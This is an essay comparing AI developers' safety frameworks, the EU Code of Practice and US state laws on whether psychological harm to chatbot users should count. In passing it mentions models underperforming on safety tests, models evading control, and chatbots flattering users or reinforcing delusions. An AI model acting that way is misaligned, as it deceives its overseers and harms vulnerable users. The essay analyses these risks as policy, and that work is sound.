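# Which harms AI alignment and safety frameworks should measure, including psychological harm to users

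## How AI safety frameworks decide which harms count

An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI sets out which dangers it tests its models for, at what thresholds, and what it must do when a model crosses one. Anthropic, which makes Claude, released the first version of its framework in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind builds Gemini, followed in May 2024, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also has one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted nine developers whose policies use capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which extra precautions begin. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that have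 since built on these frameworks.

Most of the frameworks deal with catastrophes, such as a pandemic engineered with a model's help, an attack on a power grid, or an AI system that its makers can no longer control. METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere, by contrast, emphasise risks specific to certain fields of use. But the typical framework covers little of what happens to an ordinary person who talks to a chatbot every day, and the present dispute is about such people.

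Two kinds of harm to users come up repeatedly. Psychological harm is lasting damage to a person's mental health, emotional life or relationships. For example, a man who half suspects that his neighbours are spying on him might become certain of it after raising the idea every night for a month with a chatbot that keeps agreeing. Cognitive harm is damage to a person's ability to learn, reason, judge or decide for themselves. A student who hands every essay to a chatbot for two years, for example, might find that she cannot build an argument alone. Neither example involves a weapon, an attacker or a user who has broken a rule.

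### The layers of safety practice

Developers also deal with harm outside the framework, including in the model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. The document sets out the principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority when they conflict, and what the model should refuse. Of the places where developers deal with harm, it is the closest to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. A company that wants its chatbot to stop agreeing with the man about his neighbours would naturally write that in the model specification and train the model to behave that way.

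A usage policy sets rules for customers rather than for the model. It forbids things like fraud or weapons work, and the company enforces it by blocking requests or closing accounts. Such a policy does much to stop people who want to do harm but less to protect users who are being harmed. Even so, Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), leaves concerns other than catastrophe to the company's Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

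A system card is a report of a new model's test results, which the developer publishes alongside the model. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits OpenAI to publishing its framework findings with each frontier release. System cards also include results that no framework calls for, and recent ones include tests on mental health.

After release, developers collect user feedback, scan conversations for problems and investigate incidents. They publish some of this work. For example, OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a community safety report, dated October 30, 2026, with new protections for teenagers.

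A release gate is a test that can stop or delay a model's release under a rule the company set in advance. Monitoring means measuring and reporting a harm without such a rule. For example, a company is monitoring if it publishes a monthly count of conversations that show emotional reliance, an attachment to the chatbot that displaces relationships, duties or wellbeing. The count would be a release gate if the company had also committed to holding back its next model whenever the count passed a set limit. A test run before launch is still monitoring if no score on it could delay the launch.

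### One harm's way through a framework

OpenAI's handling of a model named Astra in summer 2026 is a good example because the danger of cyberattack went through every stage in public.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three tracked categories, which are types of capability that the company must measure and tie to safeguards: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability is tracked only if its risk meets five criteria, one of which is severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

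For each category, the company then writes a threat model, which explains how the capability would lead to harm and who would use it. In cybersecurity, the company worries that a capable model would remove a current limit on the number of attacks, which is that skilled attackers are scarce and work slowly. The company uses the threat model to set two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate an entire operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

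In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded from its evaluations of Astra and the assessments of experts that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra was below the threshold, even though nobody had shown that Astra had crossed it.

The threshold then determines the safeguards. A model at High needs adequate protections before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. At Critical, the written rule requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard. OpenAI's response with its Astra model was closer to a partial stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a slowdown,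 with a pause for internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" stayed paused. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly in response to a separate security incident involving the company Hugging Face. New automated monitoring of its models' activity added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

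In the final step, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the outcome. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and described the stronger safeguards it would apply for release. OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public. The review process made the release slower and much more expensive, roughly as one would expect if the process were working.

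All of this depends on the first step, choosing which categories of harm to track. Suppose OpenAI's testers found that a new model confirmed users' delusions twice as often as the old one. The Preparedness Framework would not oblige the company to hold the model back, because it has no tracked category for this harm, and therefore no threat model or threshold to judge the result against. The company might well hold the model back anyway, under some other procedure or because its executives were alarmed.

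Frameworks also mostly test capability, meaning what a model can do when someone asks or pushes it. Flattering a vulnerable user is a propensity, meaning something a model tends to do in ordinary use. A new model may flatter users more often than its predecessor did, even if it is no more capable of flattery. Frameworks do consider some propensities. For example, OpenAI's research categories, which the company studies but has not yet tied to thresholds of their own, include a model's tendency to underperform on safety tests. But OpenAI is interested in such propensities because they could defeat its safeguards against catastrophe.

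### What the frameworks cover in December 2026

OpenAI now uses two frameworks. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The company wrote the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to meet its duties under Californian and European law. This framework sets a much lower threshold for harm, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. It also covers more categories of risk, four in all: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

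OpenAI describes the fourth, manipulation, in terms of influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns rather than harm to users. It is also the only one of the four without risk tiers. For the other three, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the area is so new, and adds that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before it. That is reasonable for influence operations, since people run these campaigns after they have access to the model. However, it leaves manipulation, which OpenAI tracked until its 2025 revision, on the list without a threshold that could block a release. The single-incident test would fit psychological harm poorly in any case, because damage that builds up in thousands of separate conversations over a year is hard to describe as one incident,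 however large the total.

OpenAI announced several changes to how it handles risk between August and November 2026, but they do not seem to have altered its list of harms. In its August post on pacing, the company wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, with changes to monitoring, alignment and the security of its research environments. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still "working on a framework to codify" ways to document that a training run is safe. In November it let four outside groups begin to assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under the arrangements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two days later it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview that runs from research through internal use to public release and is organised around containment, misalignment and misuse. Version 2 of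 the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, still appears to be the latest published text.

Anthropic's policy has gone through more revisions. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and on December 2 Anthropic still listed it as current. The company sets the bar higher than either OpenAI document does, at least in words: by catastrophic risk it means harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and it gives no figure. The policy has four thresholds:

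- a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- a model that can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- a model that people rely on heavily in high-stakes settings and that could carry out sabotage there, raising the odds of a later global catastrophe;
- a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, above all in AI itself.

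Thresholds in this policy are less binding than they once were. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. The company has replaced the older promise with regular reports on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, gives more than sixty pages to a single threat model, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

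Anthropic can still stop a release anyway, as it did at the end of November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay from that month by its chief executive, Amodei, starts with the familiar dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model.

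Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to naming an effect on the minds of people who talk to a model. Version 3.1, dated April 17, covers four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and a combined domain for AI research and misalignment. For each domain, Google defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google does not set a threshold in deaths or dollars for "severe".

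Google's manipulation domain has one such level. A model reaches "harmful manipulation level 1" when it has "manipulative capabilities sufficient to enable it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior". The change must happen in particular high-stakes settings, as people interact with the model, and must be reasonably likely to lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

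Much of this wording would fit the man and his neighbours, since his beliefs changed substantially over the course of interactions with a model. His case still doesn't qualify, for two reasons. First, a single ruined life is not severe harm in Google's sense, and someone would have to make the case for counting many such lives together. Second, Google files manipulation under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm, and his case has no threat actor. Google labels the level exploratory and calls research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent". It also recommends less costly security for such a model than it might otherwise, because these harms unfold more slowly and society has its own defences against them.

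The April version added "tracked capability levels", a set of thresholds below the critical ones, for harm that the glossary calls "significant but not severe". (OpenAI's tracked categories, by contrast, are its main list.) A formal tier for harms short of catastrophe seems well suited to harms to users, but Google has set only two such levels so far. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks of less than severe scale. The other covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google cannot rule out their undermining human control. Neither covers manipulation, though the company writes that it may add levels for other risks as its threat modelling develops.

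That choice affects how Google decides whether to release a model under the framework. When a model reaches a level of either kind, Google releases it outside the company only after an internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. The body may consider factors such as whether rival models already offer the same capability with weaker protection. When a model reaches no level, Google deems its risk acceptable under the framework without further argument. Google has other safety practices for other harms, which it points to, but they are not part of this procedure.

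### The EU Code of Practice

The companies wrote these lists themselves, but in Europe a list also comes from outside the companies. The EU's AI Act puts special duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice from July 2025 offers them a voluntary way to comply. The list is in the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission on the assumption that it would apply to some 5 to 15 companies.

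A company that signs has to identify systemic risks by two routes. The first is a fixed list. Appendix 1.4 names four "specified systemic risks", which every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks;
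- harmful manipulation, "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through the targeting of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

These are the four categories in OpenAI's governance framework, often word for word. The manipulation entry comes closer to describing a chatbot and its user, because it mentions multi-turn conversations and people who cannot reasonably detect the influence on them. But the words "strategic" and "targeting" suggest someone acting on purpose.

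The second route is open-ended. Signatories must compile a list of other risks that their model could pose, starting from five broad types in Appendix 1.1, the first of which is "Risks to public health". The appendix also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including "risks to critical sectors or infrastructure, public mental health, freedom of expression". A company therefore cannot properly leave mental health off its initial list, but it can remove it at the next step, when it checks each risk against Appendix 1.2. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale.

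The first condition, that a risk be specific to frontier models, is the difficult one for psychological harm, and the text does not settle whether it is met. A company could argue that it is not, because a chatbot from some years ago could also agree with a man's delusions about his neighbours. Others could reply that newer models are more persuasive, and could point to the appendix's secondary characteristics, which include risks that grow with a model's reach and risks that are hard to reverse.

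Once a signatory accepts a risk as systemic, it must write scenarios for it, estimate its probability and severity, and set criteria for what is acceptable. For the four specified risks, those criteria must include measurable tiers based on capability. For any other risk, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers are not appropriate, and this option seems well suited to psychological harm. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must, as necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it. A signatory that accepted mental health as a systemic risk would therefore have to judge that risk acceptable before releasing a model.

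Outside that procedure, the chapter has a reporting duty that explicitly covers mental harm. A signatory that learns its model was involved in "serious harm to a person's health (mental and/or physical)", or suspects a reasonably likely causal link, must report to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death. Serious harm to one person is enough to trigger the duty, a far lower threshold than any in the company frameworks, but it leads to a report and an investigation, with no automatic effect on the model.

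Outsiders can't easily see how companies have used the open-ended route. OpenAI's governance framework also serves as its public summary under the Code, and it lists only the four specified risks. The AI Office receives the unredacted version, which may include a longer analysis with reasons for leaving public mental health off the list.

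## The case for reserving safety frameworks for catastrophes

Software companies usually learn how a product fails by releasing it, then fix the problems users report. OpenAI dealt with distressed users in roughly this way in 2025. When it launched GPT-5, it was still working on better tests for mental and emotional distress. On October 3 it updated ChatGPT's default model with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of what the company wanted.

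Nobody would want to learn in this way whether a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon. The first clear evidence might be an outbreak, and an update to the model would do nothing for the people already infected. This difference is the main argument for keeping safety frameworks narrow. In a footnote to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI accepts that past releases are an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that a new kind of severe harm may need significant safeguards even though it has never happened. A release gate suits such a harm because it doesn't wait for a first case. Where a harm shows up early and in small numbers, a company can watch for it and correct the model. (The small numbers are still people, so the argument depends on the correction coming quickly.)

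Withholding a model may even backfire when the problem is how it responds to users. If OpenAI holds back a model because it is too good at hacking, people keep using an older model that is safer because it is worse at hacking. But if OpenAI had held back the October update because it still did badly on some tests, people in distress would have kept talking to the August version, which responded to them worse.

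OpenAI says it chose to count only harm to thousands of people, or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". OpenAI (2023) gave a similar reason in the first version of the framework, saying it intended to "go deep" in each tracked category and wanted to keep the set "relatively compact".

Even one category of harm can create a lot of work. In the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI went through its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Its new monitoring alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A company that tried to do this much for a dozen categories would probably do most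 of them badly.

The shortage of staff is partly a company's own choice, though. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. In any case, the categories need mostly different specialists, since a psychiatrist who writes tests for emotional reliance would not otherwise work on network security. But the categories share the time of the Safety Advisory Group and the executives, which is harder to expand than staff.

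Hard commitments also need clear thresholds. In August OpenAI treated its Astra model as possibly Critical because it could not rule that out. Such a rule works only if testers can sometimes rule the danger out. If the category were "harm to users' emotional lives", no chatbot would ever pass, because among millions of users some will always end up worse off. The company would have to stop releasing models or, more likely, get used to signing off on a category that nobody takes seriously. Its executives might then treat biological risks the same way.

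This argument is good in principle, but a narrow list has not made every commitment firm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, pointed out that the 2025 text left the response to Critical capabilities largely unspecified. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level, but Astra seems to have reached it before the update was finished. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document in August, when it already suspected that Astra was Critical.

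### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria, which draw in part on a framework from Meta:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm, and frontier AI makes it possible.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model ends in harm above OpenAI's bar.
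- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The table applies them to three harms. The verdicts are inferences from the wording, and OpenAI might dispute some of them.

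| Criterion | Help with a biological weapon | Suicide after long chatbot conversations | Slow emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Meets it. A model could guide a novice through work that now takes an expert. | Arguable. A path to one death is easy to describe, but a path to thousands runs through many separate cases. | Arguable. A chatbot can crowd out friends and duties, but the steps from there to grave injury are less clear. |
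| Measurable | Meets it. Experts write tests of the knowledge and laboratory skills involved. | Arguable. Tests can score replies to a user in distress, but the scores may not track deaths. | Arguable. OpenAI has a benchmark for emotional reliance, but the harm builds up over months. |
| Severe | Meets it. OpenAI's worst case is millions of deaths. | Fails for any one case. Arguable if deaths among all users count together. | Fails for most people, whose reliance is no grave injury. Arguable if the worst cases are numerous. |
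| Net new | Meets it. Novices could not do this with the tools of 2021. | Fails, because suicide is old. Arguable if the scale and low cost of the conversations count. | Fails, because people also came to depend on games and social media. Arguable if scale and low cost count. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Meets it. An outbreak can outrun any remedy. | Arguable. Nobody can undo a death, but a company can act on early cases to prevent later ones. | Fails, because it is gradual and people can recover. Arguable for those who do not. |

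The verdict on suicide in the bottom row follows from applying OpenAI's criterion to the severe outcome, which means thousands of deaths, rather than to a single death, which can't be remedied. If the deaths came one by one over several years, the company would have time to notice the first and prevent most of the rest. With a pathogen, it might not have that time. This reasoning is cold toward the people who have died, but it is consistent and identifies a real difference between the two dangers.

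The table shows a weaker case for listing emotional reliance than for listing suicide, and emotional reliance would probably stay off the list even under a generous reading. Suicide comes much closer to qualifying. Whether it does depends on whether separate deaths count together and whether an old harm on a new scale counts as new. OpenAI's wording leaves both questions open.

### How persuasion left the list

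OpenAI once tracked a risk to what people believe. Its framework of December 2023 had four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; model autonomy; and persuasion. OpenAI rated models in each from low to critical. The persuasion rating depended on what kind of human effort a model could make almost free. A model rated low was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and one rated medium matched a typical opinion piece or a conversation with a random stranger. A high rating meant the influence of a "country-wide change agent", enough to dramatically affect elections. A model rated critical could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or below after safeguards, a rule that covered persuasion for sixteen months.

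Even that gate would have caught little psychological harm. OpenAI was thinking of elections, scams and secrets. Its critical level required a model that could sway almost anyone, so a model that could mislead only people who were already unwell might have stayed far below it.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It would rely instead on the Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It said many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for state laws on showing where AI content comes from. It also said persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but not which criteria they failed. The same revision put nuclear and radiological weapons in a research category, but did not put persuasion there.

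*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, cites an anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI who thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said that persuasion is difficult to test for before release, and that it is more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. He has a point about ambivalence, since researchers at Cornell and MIT, whom the article also mentions, found that talking to a chatbot could get people to question conspiracy theories, and many people would want a model to be good at that.

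Other experts disliked the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned of a "troubling trend" if companies dropped risks from their frameworks just as their systems came closer to posing them. Her worry fits persuasion better than cybersecurity, which OpenAI kept on the list and which later delayed it by weeks. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, raised the objection that matters most for ordinary users. She argued that the decision ignored context, because persuasion can be "existentially dangerous to individuals such as children" even if society is in no danger. OpenAI's definition of severe harm excludes that kind of danger unless it reaches thousands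 of people.

Some critics also disputed that the effects of persuasion can be remedied. A victim of a cyberattack wants the damage repaired, but someone whom a model has convinced of something false may not want help. A man who is certain that his neighbours are spying on him will not look for a remedy, and he may distrust anyone who offers one. OpenAI could correct its model for future users, but this would not necessarily change his mind.

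OpenAI's appeal to society has a similar weakness. Labels on AI-generated content could help readers judge a fake opinion piece, but they would do little against a model at the critical level of persuasion that OpenAI once defined. Persuasion at that level seems like a danger that a company should test for before release, even if the lower levels fit a threshold badly.

### The same line in state law

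American legislators have drawn the line in much the same place. California's law of September 2025 is the first US statute to focus squarely on AI safety, according to Wharton's *SB 53*, a business school's guide for developers. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

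- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

California's definition also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, which is similar to OpenAI's "net new" criterion. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm to which the model did not materially contribute as well.

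New York has copied California's definition almost word for word. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps the numerical thresholds, the single-incident requirement, the list of what the model must do and the exclusions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

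The threshold of 50 people is far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands, but the difference matters little for chatbot users. If 60 people died by suicide in one year after similar conversations with the same model, a jury might well find that the model contributed to their deaths. The deaths would still almost certainly fall outside both laws, because each would be a separate incident and because encouraging a suicide is not on the list.

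This agreement between companies and legislators is weaker evidence for the narrow view than it might seem, because the legislators largely adopted the companies' idea of what a safety framework is for. Both legislatures noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry practice, and then made them compulsory. Legislators could also address harm to users in other laws, such as those on companion chatbots, so a narrow definition in one statute does not mean that they thought the other harms unimportant.

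New York's law gives companies a new reason to keep their lists of harms short. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company's lawyers would advise it not to promise anything about emotional reliance that it could not measure. But the penalties also make it more useful to list a harm, because they give a framework's promises some legal force. California's definition of catastrophic risk is unlikely to widen by itself, because the law requires a yearly review of the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not of catastrophic risk.

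### What the criteria track

"Net new" makes more sense as a question about causes than as a measure of moral importance, because a death is no less bad if people died in the same way before 2021. Holding back a model does not prevent a harm that would have happened anyway. But a model that raised the suicide rate would have caused the extra deaths, even though suicide existed long before it.

In the categories it tracks, OpenAI seems to accept that a harm can qualify without being new in kind. It worries partly about the number of cyberattacks, and in biology it worries that attacks with known agents will become more likely and more frequent. These outcomes qualify because the criterion also covers old outcomes on a new scale, at a new cost or caused by new people. On the same reading, the harm from a chatbot that agrees with delusional people for hours every night, in private and for almost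 no money, could qualify too.

The "instantaneous" criterion has even less to do with how bad a harm is. A slower harm gives a company more time to respond, but only if someone is looking for it, and slow harms are often hard to notice because no single event marks them. The criterion is therefore reasonable only if monitoring after release leads to action. Monitoring did lead OpenAI to act with GPT-5 in October 2025, but the Preparedness Framework did not require it to.

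OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons is the clearest sign that its tracked list is not a ranking of importance. In 2025 it moved them from that list to its research categories, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, and promised to develop better threat models and tests. OpenAI could have made psychological harm a research category too, although it would first have had to accept that harms to separate users can add up to a severe one.

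OpenAI also relaxed its "irremediable" criterion for AI self-improvement, justifying the category by calling the risk "potentially irremediable". Faster AI research doesn't harm anyone directly, but OpenAI tracks it because new risks might emerge faster than people can deal with them.

Unlike the state laws, OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so many separate harms could add up to a severe one. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, even a very small increase in a rare harm could affect enough people to meet the definition.

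Philosophers have long disputed whether many minor harms can outweigh a grave one, for example, whether any number of headaches could be worse than a death. That dispute matters for mild emotional reliance, since someone might reasonably deny that a million slightly lonelier evenings amount to a catastrophe. It does not apply to suicide, because a thousand deaths spread across a thousand towns are as many as a thousand in one city, and each person who died lost just as much.

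The practical objections to adding up harms are stronger. Each suicide has several causes, so a model's contribution might be visible only in statistics, long after release. A fair total would also have to subtract the people a chatbot helped, and testing the model can't show how many there were. The total also depends heavily on how many people use the product, so a model with the same capabilities might cause severe harm at OpenAI and almost none at a start-up with a thousand customers.

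That last difficulty is awkward for a capability threshold, but the law already deals with something like it. California and New York reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, a measure of the company, not the model. A rule for dispersed harm could similarly take account of the number of users. It would also have to require a comparison of each new model with the one it replaces, so that people aren't left with a worse chatbot.

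## The case that safety frameworks neglect harm to individual users

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no rule that would block the release of a new chatbot because it treats vulnerable people worse than the old one did. *The Other Half of AI Safety*, an essay from May 2026, objects that companies monitor cognitive harm but never use it to decide what is unacceptable to release.

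This objection depends on four claims: that chatbots seriously harm some people in ordinary use, that there are enough of these people to matter beside the victims of a catastrophe, that companies can see the harm, and that no measurement of it can stop a release. Even if all four are true, they don't show what companies should do unless harm of this kind is a good reason to withhold a product.

The claim about damage is the hardest to establish, because people who are already unwell are also the most likely to have bad experiences. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had a recent mental health concern and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Three quarters found the conversations helpful often or very often, and only 3% found them harmful that often. People who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year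 reported about the same benefits as everyone else, but they relied on the chatbot more and had more experiences that left them worse off. They also received more replies that encouraged harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Of the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital that year, 19 had received at least one such reply.

The survey can't show that the chatbots made anyone worse, because it questioned people only once and relied on their memories. It does support a narrower claim that the critics need, that a product can please nearly everyone while harming the people least able to bear it. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would miss that harm.

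OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the 700 million users it had in mid-2025, that is about a million people a week. These people are in distress, but ChatGPT may be helping many of them. The estimate does show that OpenAI can detect some of this distress.

The essay is right that the written rules don't block a release over this kind of harm, but "never" is a little too strong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. But the update had already reached the public, and no rule in the framework had required anyone to stop it.

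Researchers seem to have neglected these harms too. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the leading AI conferences for keywords. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. Two of these were about addiction and none was about deskilling, the loss of skills that people stop practising. Its search of the technical documents for seven model families from 2022 to 2025 found the same gap. A keyword search will miss some relevant work, such as a paper on flattery that never mentions mental health, and the documents predate the mental health tests in recent system cards. Still, the choice of keywords alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that existing frameworks treat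 emotional harm narrowly or not at all.

### An argument from safety engineering

Whether a safety assessment should include psychological harm depends partly on what "safety" means. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) approaches the question from system safety, the discipline that developed around aircraft and nuclear plants. Engineers in this field define risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, and they call a system safe if its risk is acceptable. By "harm" they have traditionally meant physical harm to people and property, and more recently to the environment.

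Safety frameworks already consider some psychological effects, but mostly because those effects can lead to physical harm. A cockpit display that overloads a pilot counts as a hazard because the pilot might crash. Fearnley and colleagues want psychological harm to count in its own right.

Fearnley and colleagues leave out systemic harms, such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy. They argue first that the methods of safety engineering don't suit these harms, which develop over many years and depend on politics, culture and the economy as well as on the system. Testers can't find them by looking at a model's outputs. Second, including them would make "safety" mean the absence of anything bad. The paper cites the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas's complaint that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched the word to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". It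 also borrows a journalist's comparison with the American agency for workplace safety, which protects workers from injury and isn't expected to find new jobs for people who have been laid off.

This compromise is attractive to anyone who accepts the argument for short lists but thinks the current ones are too short. Its boundary may not hold, though. Fearnley and colleagues class the stereotyping of social groups as a systemic harm. But according to *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), Chien and Danks (2024) define harms of that type by their effects on people's psychological states. If a stereotype harms people by distressing them, it goes back on the list as a psychological harm.

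Fearnley and colleagues cite social media as a precedent. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". American states had enacted at least 50 bills to protect children online by 2024, and that year Australia passed a ban on social media for children under 16. Legislators were willing to treat psychological harm as a safety issue even though researchers still dispute how much of young people's distress social media explains, which suggests that regulators need not wait for the science to settle. The precedent is also discouraging because legislation came slowly, with the Online Safety Act passing 19 years after Facebook launched.

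Fearnley and colleagues count any emotional or mental suffering or distress as psychological harm, including passing frustration. But they call a system unsafe only if the risk of harm is unacceptable, so a chatbot that sometimes annoys people is still safe. This answers the worry that no chatbot would ever pass a test for emotional harm. The test then depends on which risks are acceptable, and they don't say how much risk of worsening a user's delusion a company may accept.

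They do show how an assessment might begin, using a standard engineering diagram called a bow-tie. The unwanted event goes in the middle, which in their example is a chatbot's abusive output. Its causes go on the left, such as developers who monitor the system too little, along with measures that could prevent the event, such as adversarial testing. The consequences go on the right, from minor upset to serious psychological harm, along with measures that could limit them, such as a cap on how much a person can use the chatbot.

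The diagram works well for abuse, which is an event, but less well for the man who suspected his neighbours. No single reply made him certain, so there is no obvious event to put in the middle. An engineer could perhaps use a later event, such as when the man stops checking his suspicions with other people, but a company would have trouble detecting that from the conversation.

### Corporate risk framing

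Some critics think companies leave these harms out because they see risk from their own point of view. On this account, companies include harms that could bring a lawsuit or a scandal and that staff can easily test for, but leave out harms from heavy use of the product because that use earns money.

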